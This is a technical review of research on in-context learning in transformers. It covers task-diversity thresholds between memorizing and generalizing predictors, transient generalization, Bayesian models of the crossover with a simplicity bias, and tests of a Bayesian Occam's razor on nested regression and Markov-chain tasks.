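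The standard runs showed the threshold without any weight decay. Raventós and colleagues suggest that implicit regularization has the same effect in these runs, meaning that gradient descent by itself tends to reach some solutions more than others. This could be the simplicity bias that Hubinger and colleagues expected of training algorithms, since ridge regression doesn't require storing a list of tasks. The inference is reasonable, but the experiments don't identify which property of the weights gradient descent favours.

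They also averaged the weights of two small networks, one trained on a finite list of tasks and one on unlimited tasks, and measured the training loss of the result. When the list had about $2^{13}$ tasks or more, the averaged network's loss was barely higher than that of the two originals. For shorter lists it was much higher. So training on a long list ends in the same region of weight space as training on unlimited tasks, even though the two losses have different optimal predictors.

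Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, as expected if limited capacity stops it from memorizing. The number of weights in a GPT-2 layer is about 12 times the square of its width, so the small network has roughly 197,000 weights and the standard one has 1.57 million. That is an eightfold difference, and the thresholds also differ by about a factor of eight. But widening the standard network did not change its threshold. The standard network also has at least six weights for every number in a list of $2^{15}$ tasks, so storage space is not an obvious limit, although a network also needs weights to use the list.

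My reading of these results, put impersonally, would be that regularization and capacity both matter and that the experiments do not separate them.

### A case with an exact solution

The general pattern has held up well. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers went from memorizing to generalizing as the number of training tasks grew, both in linear regression and in predicting draws of balls from urns, under all the conditions tried. These comparisons use networks trained for 100,000 steps, so they confirm the gradual change but do not test whether the networks reverse direction with more training. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) keeps the finite list of tasks and both reference predictors, but its network outputs a probability distribution. Researchers can sample whole sequences from this distribution to study the prior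 more directly.

Whether the change is sharp is a harder question. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, answered it for a much simpler network. Linear attention is the attention layer of a transformer without its normalization step, and they studied a single such layer. Apart from one further term, its prediction for a new input $x$ is

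$$\hat{y} = x^\top A \left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of examples and $A$ is a matrix that outer training learns. The sum is a rough estimate of the regression vector, distorted by the covariance of the inputs, and a good $A$ undoes the distortion.

They let the dimension $d$ go to infinity while the number of tasks grows as $\kappa d$, the number of examples as $\alpha d$, and the number of training sequences as $\tau d^2$. To measure memorization they subtracted the error on listed tasks from the error on new ones. Ridge regression has the same error on both, so its gap is zero. If $\alpha$ and $\tau$ also go to infinity at a fixed ratio $c = \tau/\alpha$, the gap for linear attention becomes

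$$g = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa < 1, \\ 0 & \kappa > 1, \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance. This is a sharp transition at one task per dimension. With half a task per dimension and little noise, the gap is about 0.5, on a scale where always answering zero costs about 1. One can see why. The listed vectors then span only half of the directions, and the layer learns nothing about the other half, which contains half the variance of a typical new task.

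For finite $\alpha$ and $\tau$ the kink disappears. When there are many tasks, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$, so doubling their number roughly halves it. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the formulas. Lu and colleagues also trained small nonlinear transformers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap again depended on the number of tasks per dimension, and it approached zero when that number was slightly below one.

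The theory accounts for the linear growth with dimension, but it puts the transition at one task per dimension, while Raventós and colleagues found about 2,000 per dimension. The two numbers measure different things, since a small gap between performance on old and new tasks is not enough to tell whether further training would move the network toward memorizing. More importantly, the linear layer cannot represent the memorizing predictor, which weights every listed vector by an exponential of its fit. Its transition marks the point where there are enough tasks to learn the right general method. The theory therefore leaves out the competition between memorizing and general solutions that occurs in the larger transformers.

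Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the training of a similar layer exactly over time. They split the weights into independent combinations $z_i$, each of which evolves as

$$z_i(t) = e^{-\Lambda_i t} z_i(0) + \left(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right)\frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i},$$

where $\Lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction and $b_i$ depends on the training data. With fewer training sequences than weights, some directions have zero curvature. Gradient descent then leaves those combinations at their starting values, and weight decay shrinks them to zero. This is implicit and explicit regularization in about the simplest form possible, since the data do not determine the final weights and the training procedure fills in the rest. In their model every sequence has its own task, however, so it cannot separate the number of tasks from the amount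 of data.

General bounds show no threshold either. Azizian and Hasan, who also assume one sequence per task, bound the difference between training error and error on new tasks, and their bound falls as one over the square root of the number of tasks. But an upper bound can fall smoothly even when the error itself drops suddenly.

### Competition between circuits

Sharp changes do appear in experiments on other kinds of task. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave each of $K$ random items one of two labels. A prompt showed 100 items with their labels and then repeated one of them, whose label the network had to predict. The network could recall the label from its weights or copy it from the prompt. Near $K = 10^4$, training runs that differed only in their random seed ended with one ability or the other,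 and rarely with something in between.

To explain the split, they treated memorizing and copying as separate circuits whose outputs add up. Let $\beta$ measure how selectively the network attends to the matching item and $w$ how strongly it uses the label found there. Early in training, with $N$ items in the prompt,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w e^{\beta}.$$

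Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the memorizing circuit still gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is another quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on what it has memorized. As memorization advances, $c_1$ falls and copying develops more slowly. If the network memorizes a short list completely before copying has formed, copying never forms. A longer list takes more time to memorize, so copying forms first. The threshold therefore depends on the relative speed of the two circuits, and the network may have plenty of capacity left. Nguyen and Reddy add that in other architectures capacity can be the limiting factor.

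Here, unlike in regression, the prompt always contains the answer, so copying can bring the training loss as close to zero as recall can. In regression, a network that behaves like ridge regression has a higher training loss than it could have.

Markov chains are closer to regression in this respect. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a list of $K$ chains with ten states each in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. A memorizing network infers which listed chain produced the sequence and uses that chain's stored probabilities. A generalizing network counts how often each state has followed the current state in the prompt. This also works for new chains but needs longer sequences to become accurate.

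Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. One is at about 94 chains, where the random seed determines whether the counting circuit forms, and runs fall cleanly into two groups. The relative speeds of learning the circuit and memorizing the chains explain this threshold well. When the researchers slowed the learning of the counting circuit without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving part of the network the identity of the chain it was processing, the threshold rose about tenfold.

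With more than 94 chains, the network forms the counting circuit but later memorizes the chains if trained long enough. The time before memorization starts grows as $(K_2 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2$ is estimated at about 7,000, so it is 25 times as long for 6,300 chains as for 3,500. Beyond $K_2$ the network would never memorize the chains, which they attribute to the memorizing circuit's limited ability to encode and retrieve so many. The fraction of chains that networks had memorized gave a consistent estimate of $K_2$. This boundary is still an extrapolation, because the training loss keeps falling slowly and longer training might still lead to memorization.

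The regression threshold resembles the upper boundary, at 7,000 chains. Below the threshold, the small networks of Raventós and colleagues approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, just as networks trained on between 94 and 7,000 chains generalize and later memorize. The clean split at 94 chains is therefore poor evidence that the regression threshold is sharp, and nobody has directly observed the upper boundary. If limited capacity also sets the threshold in regression, networks above it may stay near ridge regression because they cannot encode the list of training tasks, rather than because of a bias toward the simpler method. The eightfold difference in threshold between the small and standard networks fits this explanation. However, widening the standard network did not change its threshold, which does not fit. The effect of weight decay does not fit either, unless shrinking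 the weights also reduces how much the network can store.

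## How the learner's prior changes during training

Some of the networks trained on regression tasks and Markov chains could handle new tasks early in training but later lost that ability, which researchers call transience. The prior of such a network changes: it first predicts as if any task in the population were possible (the generalizing predictor), and later as if only the training tasks were (the memorizing predictor). In regression, the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss throughout training, so an explanation must account for why the generalizing predictor appears at all, as well as why it disappears.

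### The discovery of transience

Transience became widely known through *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), in which Singh, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth image to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, and each class kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore copy the label from a matching image in the prompt or recall it from its weights.

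Singh and colleagues tested separately whether a network could copy a label from the prompt and whether it could recall one learned in training. In the first test, the prompt showed two classes randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1, so only copying could beat the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, the prompt contained no matching image, so only recall could help. Accuracy on the copying test rose to a peak and then fell, while recall slowly improved and the training loss kept decreasing. Singh and colleagues ran most of their networks for 50 million steps, whereas Chan and colleagues, using identical settings in 2022, had stopped after 500,000, before the peak.

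Using more classes slowed the decline, and adding layers had no consistent effect. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, appeared to stop the decline completely within the training time the researchers tried, and recall faded instead. They concluded that copying needs smaller weights than recall. This fits the regression experiments, where stronger weight decay lowered the task-diversity threshold.

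Singh and colleagues suspected that copying and recall compete for space in the activation vectors that all layers share. Wider vectors made copying peak higher and decline more slowly. Extra width also helped when only recall could solve the training data, but it brought no consistent benefit when only copying could. So the width probably reduced the competition instead of improving copying directly. They call this evidence preliminary, and they ran each experiment with only two random seeds.

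In their task, it is unclear why the model ends up relying on recall, since recall and copying can each label every training prompt correctly. They conjecture that attention always gives a little weight to images that don't match, which makes copying slightly less certain than recall. Regression is easier to interpret because the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss, by an amount one can calculate.

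### Three settings with the same pair of predictors

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues used this advantage to model when a network switches from one predictor to the other. They trained transformers in three settings, each with a fixed list of $D$ tasks. ($M$ now stands for the memorizing predictor and $G$ for the generalizing one.)

| Setting | One task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
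|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | An urn with fixed proportions of several ball types | Averages the listed urns, weighted by how well each explains the draws | Adds one to the count of each ball type and turns the counts into probabilities |
| Regression | A regression vector | Averages the listed vectors, weighted by their fit | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with one of two labels | Compares a noisy query with every listed item and ignores the prompt | Compares the query with the items in the prompt and copies a label |

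To locate a network $h$ between the two predictors, they computed a relative distance,

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The value is 0 if the network's predictions equal those of the generalizing predictor and 1 if they equal those of the memorizing one.

All three settings showed the same pattern over 100,000 training steps. With few tasks, the networks went straight to memorizing, and with many, they often still generalized at the end. With an intermediate number, they first came close to the generalizing predictor and later to the memorizing one. This reversal sometimes occurred only over a narrow range of task numbers, and in classification often at only one or two of the values tried. The copying circuit behind the results on handwritten characters can't explain transience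 in general, because the one-layer transformers in the urn setting show transience without ever forming that circuit.

### The log-odds of memorizing over generalizing

Wurgaft and colleagues treat outer training as Bayesian inference over two hypotheses, each of which is itself a Bayesian predictor. The network's prediction is then an average of $M$ and $G$, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the training data $S$. The weights follow from the log-odds

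$$\eta = \log\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(G \mid S)} = \log\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid G)} + \log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}.$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the data. Let $L_M$ and $L_G$ be the average log losses of the two predictors on the training sequences. The log-probability that a predictor assigns to $n$ sequences is $-n$ times its average loss, so the evidence equals $n(L_G - L_M) = n\,\Delta L$. For an ideal Bayesian learner, $n$ would be the number of sequences seen so far.

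Gradient descent gets less out of each sequence, so they replace $n$ with a smaller effective number. They assume that the network's loss falls with the number of training steps $N$ as a power law, $L(N) = L(\infty) + A N^{-\alpha}$, in which $A$ sets the scale and $\alpha$ the speed of the fall. Adding up the part that depends on $N$ over training gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\, N^{1-\alpha} \qquad (\alpha < 1).$$

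Dividing this by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one update gives an effective number of updates, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ absorbs everything that does not depend on $N$. This step is the least rigorous, because the derivation divides by the average loss of the predictor in question, and inserting $L_M$ for one predictor and $L_G$ for the other would cancel the difference in evidence. The formula therefore needs the same $\gamma$ for both predictors, and $\gamma$ is best thought of as a conversion rate that the fit determines.

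The second term is the prior that outer training places on the predictors. Here they assume a simplicity bias, $P(Q) \propto 2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$, for each predictor $Q$. $K(Q)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $Q$. The exponent $\beta$ allows for the fact that a transformer may not find long programs as costly as their length suggests. The log of the prior ratio is then $-\Delta K^{\beta}$, where $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is shorthand for $\log 2\,\big(K(M)^{\beta} - K(G)^{\beta}\big)$. Together the two terms give

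$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta},$$

and the weight on the memorizing predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term dominates, so the shorter program has nearly all the weight. The loss term grows with every step while the complexity term stays fixed. Once the loss term is larger, the weight moves to the memorizing predictor.

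### When the crossover comes

The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta = 0$. Solving for $N$ gives the crossover time

$$N^* = \left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the outer exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity term quadruples the crossover time. Halving the difference in loss has the same effect. The table shows this for invented values, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$.

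| Training steps | Loss term | Weight on memorizing, complexity term 10 | Weight on memorizing, complexity term 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | below 0.001 |
| 22,500 | 15 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 40,000 | 20 | above 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 62,500 | 25 | above 0.999 | 0.993 |

A longer list of tasks delays the crossover in two ways. The memorizing program has to contain the list, so its complexity grows. The two predictors also become more alike on the training data, which shrinks $\Delta L$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and the list makes up nearly all of the memorizing program. Doubling the list then multiplies the complexity term by about 1.4 and the crossover time by 2, and the smaller loss difference delays the crossover further. The model therefore predicts that the crossover time grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues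 found this in the urn setting, although their last two measured crossovers departed from the predicted curve because memorization had slowed.

The small networks of Raventós and colleagues came closest to ridge regression at a step that grew much more slowly with the number of tasks than the crossover time did, with an exponent of only 0.47. That step is where the reversal begins, and the crossover time is its halfway point, so both growth rates can hold if networks trained on more tasks also take longer to complete the reversal.

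### How well the model fits

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it with compression software. They bundled each predictor's Python code with any data it needs, such as the table of listed urns, and compressed the bundle with each of four programs. They used the size of the smallest resulting file as the estimate of $K$. They calculated $\Delta L$ directly from the two predictors, which left only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as free parameters.

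They fitted these three parameters to the outputs of networks from 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, using 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and holding out the rest. They repeated this for 72 such sets of runs, varying the prompt length, the number of dimensions and the width of the network. Comparing the predicted outputs with the networks' outputs gave a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification. The predicted weight on memorizing correlated at 0.98 or above with the relative distance in every setting, although they had not fitted it to that quantity.

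This is a strong result for only three parameters, since the formula has to account for both the number of tasks and the length of training. But the held-out combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they mostly test interpolation. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, memorization came much too early, and without $\beta$, the penalty on complexity was far too strong.

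When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the MLP layers, which process each position in the sequence separately, the networks memorized more and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. By this measure, wider networks penalize complexity less.

That seems to contradict Singh and colleagues' finding that copying declined more slowly in wider networks, but they widened the vectors that copying and recall share. The other group widened the MLP layers, where earlier work had located memorized information, so the extra width mainly adds storage. In the experiments on handwritten characters, weight decay also slowed the loss of copying when applied to the MLP layers alone, but not when applied to the attention layers alone.

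### What the fit takes for granted

Predictors may rank differently by compressed code size than by how hard they are for a transformer to implement. The estimates leave out the standard software library that all the predictors call, so an operation that is one short command in Python adds little to the estimated size even if a transformer needs several layers for it. In the three classification conditions with 16 dimensions, the code for memorizing a few items compressed to about the same size as the code for copying, and the two had similar losses. The model therefore favored neither clearly, although the networks clearly memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues repaired the fit by multiplying the estimated size of the copying program by five in these three conditions only. This is reasonable if copying is hard for a transformer to implement, but they chose the factor by hand after seeing the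 mismatch.

The simplicity bias is also an assumption of the model. The fit supports a penalty that grows with the length of the task list and that the training loss eventually outweighs. Limited storage or the slower formation of a memorizing circuit could produce such a penalty, and the fitted $\beta$ would not distinguish between them. The drop in $\beta$ with MLP width, for example, might only mean that a wider layer has more room for the list. Nguyen and Reddy explained similar changes by the relative speeds at which two circuits learn, without assuming a preference for short programs.

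The weights in the average depend on $N$ and $D$ but not on the prompt, which is unusual for a Bayesian account. Suppose a regression network trained only on the slopes $-1$ and $+1$, with noise variance 0.25, has reached the point where both predictors have equal weight. After four copies of the pair $(1, 0.5)$, the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 1 and ridge regression 0.47, so the model's answer is 0.74. A Bayesian learner that gave the two priors even odds before the prompt would also use the examples to judge between them. Because four outputs of 0.5 are unlikely if the slope is $1$ or $-1$, this learner would lower the weight of the list of training slopes to 24% and estimate 0.60. Comparing networks' answers on such prompts with those of the two rules would show whether a network halfway through the crossover has a single prior. The published model covers only sequences from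 the training tasks, where evidence in the prompt usually favours the list.

The model also doesn't cover the earliest part of training. An untrained network matches neither predictor, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply the formula only once some average of the two describes the network reasonably well.

### A complexity measure taken from the network

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead measured complexity in the trained weights. They used two-layer transformers in eight dimensions, with lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks. Every list contained the same first task, so they could compare all the networks on sequences from it.

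Researchers recorded each network's predictions throughout training and looked for the directions in which they varied most, without using the formulas for the memorizing predictor or ridge regression. The direction with the second most variation tracked the difference between these two predictors. Networks trained on very few tasks moved straight toward the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks grew, the networks increasingly moved toward ridge regression first. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge regression and then left it, while those trained on 362 or more stayed there until training ended. This boundary is far lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found, but it reflects only where the networks stood after a fixed amount of training.

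To explain the detour, Carroll and colleagues use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It describes a Bayesian posterior over the network's weights. After $n$ samples, the log-odds of the region around a memorizing solution over the region around a ridge solution are approximately

$$n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda \,\log n,$$

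where $\Delta L$ is again the loss advantage of memorizing and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the two solutions' local learning coefficients. This coefficient acts as an effective number of parameters. To estimate it, they sampled weights near a solution and measured how much the loss rose on average. If the loss hardly changes in many directions, the coefficient is low.

Both formulas balance a growing loss advantage against a complexity penalty, but they predict different timing. In this formula, the advantage grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty grows slowly. With $\Delta L = 0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda = 50$, for example, the crossover comes at about 54,500 samples. Doubling $\Delta\lambda$ slightly more than doubles that number, to about 116,700, whereas in the other model it quadruples the time to crossover when $\alpha = 0.5$. Carroll and colleagues use their formula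 only for qualitative predictions, since gradient descent does not sample from a Bayesian posterior.

Carroll and colleagues' measurements partly confirm the explanation. In networks that memorized, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where transience began. With the fewest tasks, it was lower than for ridge regression, which explains why those networks memorized without first approximating ridge regression. Compression had not captured this in classification, where a few memorized items should have counted as simpler than a general method. Above 32 tasks, however, the coefficient stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks had only partly approximated the memorizing predictor.

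An architecture-dependent measure of complexity avoids the problem that what is simple in Python may not be simple for a transformer. But it requires a trained network, so it cannot assign a complexity to the memorizing predictor for a list that no network has memorized. Predicting what happens above the threshold would require knowing that complexity.

### Four strategies on Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on lists of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains with ten states each, and they needed four strategies, rather than two predictors, to describe the results. The strategies differ in whether the network uses the listed chains or relies only on the prompt, and in whether it considers how often each state occurs (unigram statistics) or how often each state follows another (bigram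 statistics). Shuffling the prompt distinguishes unigram from bigram strategies, because it preserves the frequencies of the states but destroys the information about their order.

With 128 chains, predictions for both listed and new chains improved abruptly after about 600 steps. Later, predictions for new chains worsened again while those for listed chains did not, which is another form of transience. Park and colleagues reproduced the network's outputs almost exactly as a weighted average of the four strategies, and they describe transience as a change in which strategy dominates. They fitted the weights separately for each training length and number of chains, so the averages describe how the strategies compete but do not predict which one will dominate. On the grids Wurgaft and colleagues used, this approach would often require more than 900 fitted parameters instead of three.

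The unigram strategies do not fit the contrast between a narrow and a broad prior. Predicting from state frequencies alone is not optimal for either the listed chains or the population, because it ignores the current state. A network that uses this strategy in effect models the data as coming from a simpler process than the true one. This stage is not visible in the urn setting, because the order of the draws carries no information there. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that adding the missing strategies to their model would be straightforward, but they have not done it.

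### Training above the threshold

In the model, the loss term grows without limit as long as $\Delta L$ is positive and $\alpha$ is below 1, so every network should eventually memorize. This conflicts with the threshold experiments, in which Raventós and colleagues found that more training moved networks above the threshold toward ridge regression. They argued that this would continue.

Wurgaft and colleagues present their own regression runs as a refutation. In runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks still generalized after 100,000 steps and were still getting closer to ridge regression. But they were approaching the memorizing predictor even faster, so the relative distance kept rising. For example, suppose the two predictors are 1 unit apart. A network whose distance is 0.20 from ridge regression and 1.00 from the memorizing predictor has a relative distance of 0.10. If those distances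 fall to 0.15 and 0.90 with further training, the relative distance rises to 0.125, even though the network is now closer to ridge regression.

So the observations are compatible, and the disagreement is about what would happen with much more training. "Refutation" seems too strong for this evidence. The new runs used lists of a few hundred tasks, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for their standard network. Many of Wurgaft and colleagues' trajectories also levelled off before memorization was complete, contrary to their model. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes corrected this, but the correction was fragile. In one regression experiment, it worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to build up at the start but failed when it took 5,000.

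The threshold experiments also don't show that generalization lasts forever, since a sufficiently late crossover would look the same. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the crossover time can approach infinity as $\Delta L$ approaches zero. A small $\Delta L$ cannot fully explain the delay in eight-dimensional regression, because the memorizing predictor still has a clear advantage with 32,768 tasks once the prompt has enough examples. Either the complexity term would have to account for most of the delay, or the network would have to be unable to store the list of tasks. Carroll and colleagues face the same difficulty, because their theory predicts that ridge regression is always replaced eventually. They list limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the network's ability to change as possible reasons why it was not. They also allow that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian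 selection in this respect, and leave the question open.

### Whether generalizing is non-Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues described in-context learning above the threshold as non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues object that ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the population those tasks came from. Park and colleagues likewise note that using the listed chains and using only the prompt are both Bayesian, but with different priors.

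Much of this dispute is about which prior to treat as the standard. Everyone involved accepts that ridge regression is Bayesian inference under a Gaussian prior. Calling the in-context learner "non-Bayesian" is accurate if it means that the learner lacks the prior that would minimize its training loss, but misleading if it suggests that the learner does not average over tasks according to their posterior probability.

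Wurgaft and colleagues also claim that, in the outer training, choosing the generalizing predictor can be the Bayesian choice for a learner that favours short programs. This is harder to assess, because one can describe almost any outcome as Bayesian by choosing the prior over predictors after seeing the outcome. The claim still has substance because the same formula also predicts how the outcome changes with the number of tasks and the length of training. It is weakest where the complexity estimate needed adjusting by hand and where the trajectories did not reach memorization. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude only that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a simplicity bias and a less than ideal use of the data.

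### Simple learners with broad priors

Outer training in these models favours simple predictors, but the predictor it selects need not favour simple hypotheses. In the urn setting, the generalizing predictor has a very short program, which adds one to each count. This program is equivalent to a prior that treats all possible proportions of balls as equally likely, so it gives no extra weight to an urn with only red balls.

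With two colours and three red balls drawn, the generalizing predictor gives the next ball a probability of $(3+1)/(3+2) = 0.80$ of being red. A learner that favours simple urns, with half of its prior on single-colour urns and that half divided equally between the two colours, would give a probability of 0.93. Its program would be slightly longer than the generalizing predictor's because it has to handle the special cases, so a bias toward short programs would slightly favour the generalizing predictor. A memorizing network could also have the stronger preference for simple urns if its training list contained mostly single-colour urns.

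## Choosing between simple and complex explanations of the same examples

A simple learner need not prefer simple hypotheses, as the urn example showed. Testing for that preference requires prompts that a simple and a complex hypothesis explain equally well. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) built such prompts in *In-Context Occam's Razor* from nested classes of tasks, where every simple task is a special case of the complex class. A learner could therefore assume that every prompt comes from the complex class, and no example would contradict it.

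### Nested classes of Markov chains and regression tasks

The main experiment used Markov chains over three symbols. In an order-1 chain, the next symbol depends only on the previous symbol, and in an order-3 chain it depends on the previous three. An order-1 chain has three rows of probabilities, one for each possible previous symbol. Each row has two free parameters because its probabilities sum to one, so the chain has 6 in total. An order-3 chain has 27 rows and therefore 54 free parameters.

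For each training sequence, Deora and colleagues picked one of the two orders with equal probability, drew each row of a new chain's transition matrix uniformly at random, and generated 300 symbols. After training, they tested the network on new chains and compared its next-symbol predictions with the bigram and tetragram statistics of each sequence. Tetragram statistics record how often each symbol has followed the current run of three. The predictions were close to the bigram statistics on order-1 sequences and the tetragram statistics on order-3 sequences. A network trained on orders 1 and 2 likewise matched its predictions to the order of the sequence.

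In the regression version, the examples had no noise. Half of the tasks used all $d$ inputs, and the other half, the simple tasks, used only the first $d/2$. Suppose there are ten inputs and a simple task has produced between five and nine examples. Some weight vector on the first five inputs fits them exactly, but so do infinitely many vectors on all ten. The network's predictions were much closer to those of least squares on the first five inputs than to those of the shortest ten-component vector that fits the examples.

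### Deriving the Bayesian Occam's razor

Bayes' rule compares classes by their marginal likelihood, the probability of the examples $X$ averaged over all tasks $\theta$ in a class $s$:

$$p(X \mid s) = \int p(X \mid \theta, s)\, p(\theta \mid s)\, d\theta, \qquad p(s \mid X) \propto p(s)\, p(X \mid s).$$

The complex class contains tasks that fit the examples as well as the best simple task, but it also contains many that fit badly, and these lower the class's average fit. This penalty is the Bayesian Occam's razor, and it applies even if both classes have the same prior probability.

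Another of Deora and colleagues' experiments gives a case small enough to solve exactly. A simple grammar produces the strings *ab* and *ba*, and a complex one also produces *aa* and *bb*, with the probabilities of the strings drawn uniformly at random. If all of the first $n$ strings are *ab* or *ba*, then

$$\frac{p(X \mid \text{simple})}{p(X \mid \text{complex})} = \frac{(n+2)(n+3)}{6}.$$

The ratio is 2 after one string and 57 after 16, which is about as many strings as fit in the 50-symbol prompts. A complex grammar might produce *aa* and *bb* very rarely, but most would have produced one of them within 16 strings. The trained network distinguished the two grammars at this length but did worse with very short prompts. An exact Bayesian learner would also be uncertain with so few strings, since the ratio is only 3.3 after two.

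For Markov chains, Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler, in *Inferring Markov Chains*, derive the exact marginal likelihood. With $V$ symbols and uniformly random rows, it is

$$p(X \mid s) = \prod_{c} \frac{(V-1)!\,\prod_v n_{cv}!}{(n_c + V - 1)!},$$

where $c$ runs over all $V^s$ combinations of the last $s$ symbols, $n_{cv}$ counts how often $v$ followed $c$, and $n_c$ is the sum of these counts. Deora and colleagues use an approximation for a long sequence of length $T$:

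$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \log \hat{p}_s(X) - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T.$$

The first term is the log-probability of the sequence under the best-fitting chain of order $s$. The second is the usual penalty, half the number of free parameters times the log of the length. The penalties for orders 1 and 3 differ by $\frac{54-6}{2}\log T = 24 \log T$. If the data come from an order-1 chain, the two fits are nearly equal, and the smaller penalty favors order 1. If they come from an order-3 chain, order 3's advantage in fit grows in proportion to $T$ and eventually exceeds the difference in penalty.

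The approximation holds only asymptotically and is poor at the lengths in these experiments. The table applies both formulas to a cyclic sequence in which every run of four symbols occurs equally often, so both orders fit equally well.

| Sequence length | Log advantage of order 1, exact | Log advantage, $24 \log T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 14.1 | 105.5 |
| 324 | 36.6 | 138.7 |
| 1,296 | 66.4 | 172.0 |

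The exact penalty is smaller mainly because each of the 27 combinations appears in only a small part of the sequence, so the sequence provides much less data on each row than its total length suggests. Both columns keep growing, and for very long sequences they grow at the same rate.

The error is large enough to reverse the prediction. Remembering three symbols instead of one improves the log-probability of a typical order-3 sequence by very roughly 0.2 per symbol, or 60 over 300 symbols. Fitting chance variation adds about 24, for a total gain of roughly 84. The parameter-count formula approximates the penalty at that length as 137, so it would wrongly select order 1, while exact inference selects order 3 by a wide margin. The network also used tetragram statistics at this length, which matched exact inference.

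### Whether the preference is stronger than Bayes' rule requires

The main result cannot show whether the network prefers simple chains more strongly than its training mixture implies, because an exact Bayesian learner and a learner with a much stronger preference for simplicity would both output bigram statistics. Chance variation makes the odds in favor of order 1 less extreme in a typical order-1 sequence than in the table, but at 300 symbols they are usually still above a million to one.

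The regression test has the same problem in a more extreme form. Six labels that depend on only five weights must satisfy an exact linear relation, and labels from a task with ten random weights would satisfy it with probability zero. From the sixth example on, the exact posterior therefore puts all its probability on the simple class. Deora and colleagues instead derive a very large but finite ratio, because with more than $d/2$ examples their formula compares densities over spaces of different dimension. Their conclusion that the simple class is more probable is still correct.

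Shorter prompts could separate the two explanations. Suppose a network is trained on equal shares of simple tasks $y = w_1x_1$ and complex tasks $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. The prompt contains one example, $x = (1,1)$ with $y = 0.5$, and the query is $(1,0)$. The expected answer is 0.50 if the task is simple and 0.25 if it is complex. The example has a density of 0.352 under the simple class and 0.265 under the complex class, so the simple class has a posterior probability of 57% and the Bayes-optimal answer is 0.39. A network that consistently answered 0.45 on such prompts would have a stronger preference for simple tasks than Bayes-optimal prediction requires.

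Deora and colleagues measured the network's distance to each of the two solutions but did not compare it with this weighted average. They also varied the length of the Markov sequences. In short order-1 sequences, the network's predictions were far from the tetragram statistics, which they take as further support for a preference for simplicity. But in 81 symbols, each combination of three occurs only three times on average, so the raw tetragram frequencies are very noisy. A Bayesian learner that assumed order 3 would smooth these frequencies, so its predictions would also be far from the raw values.

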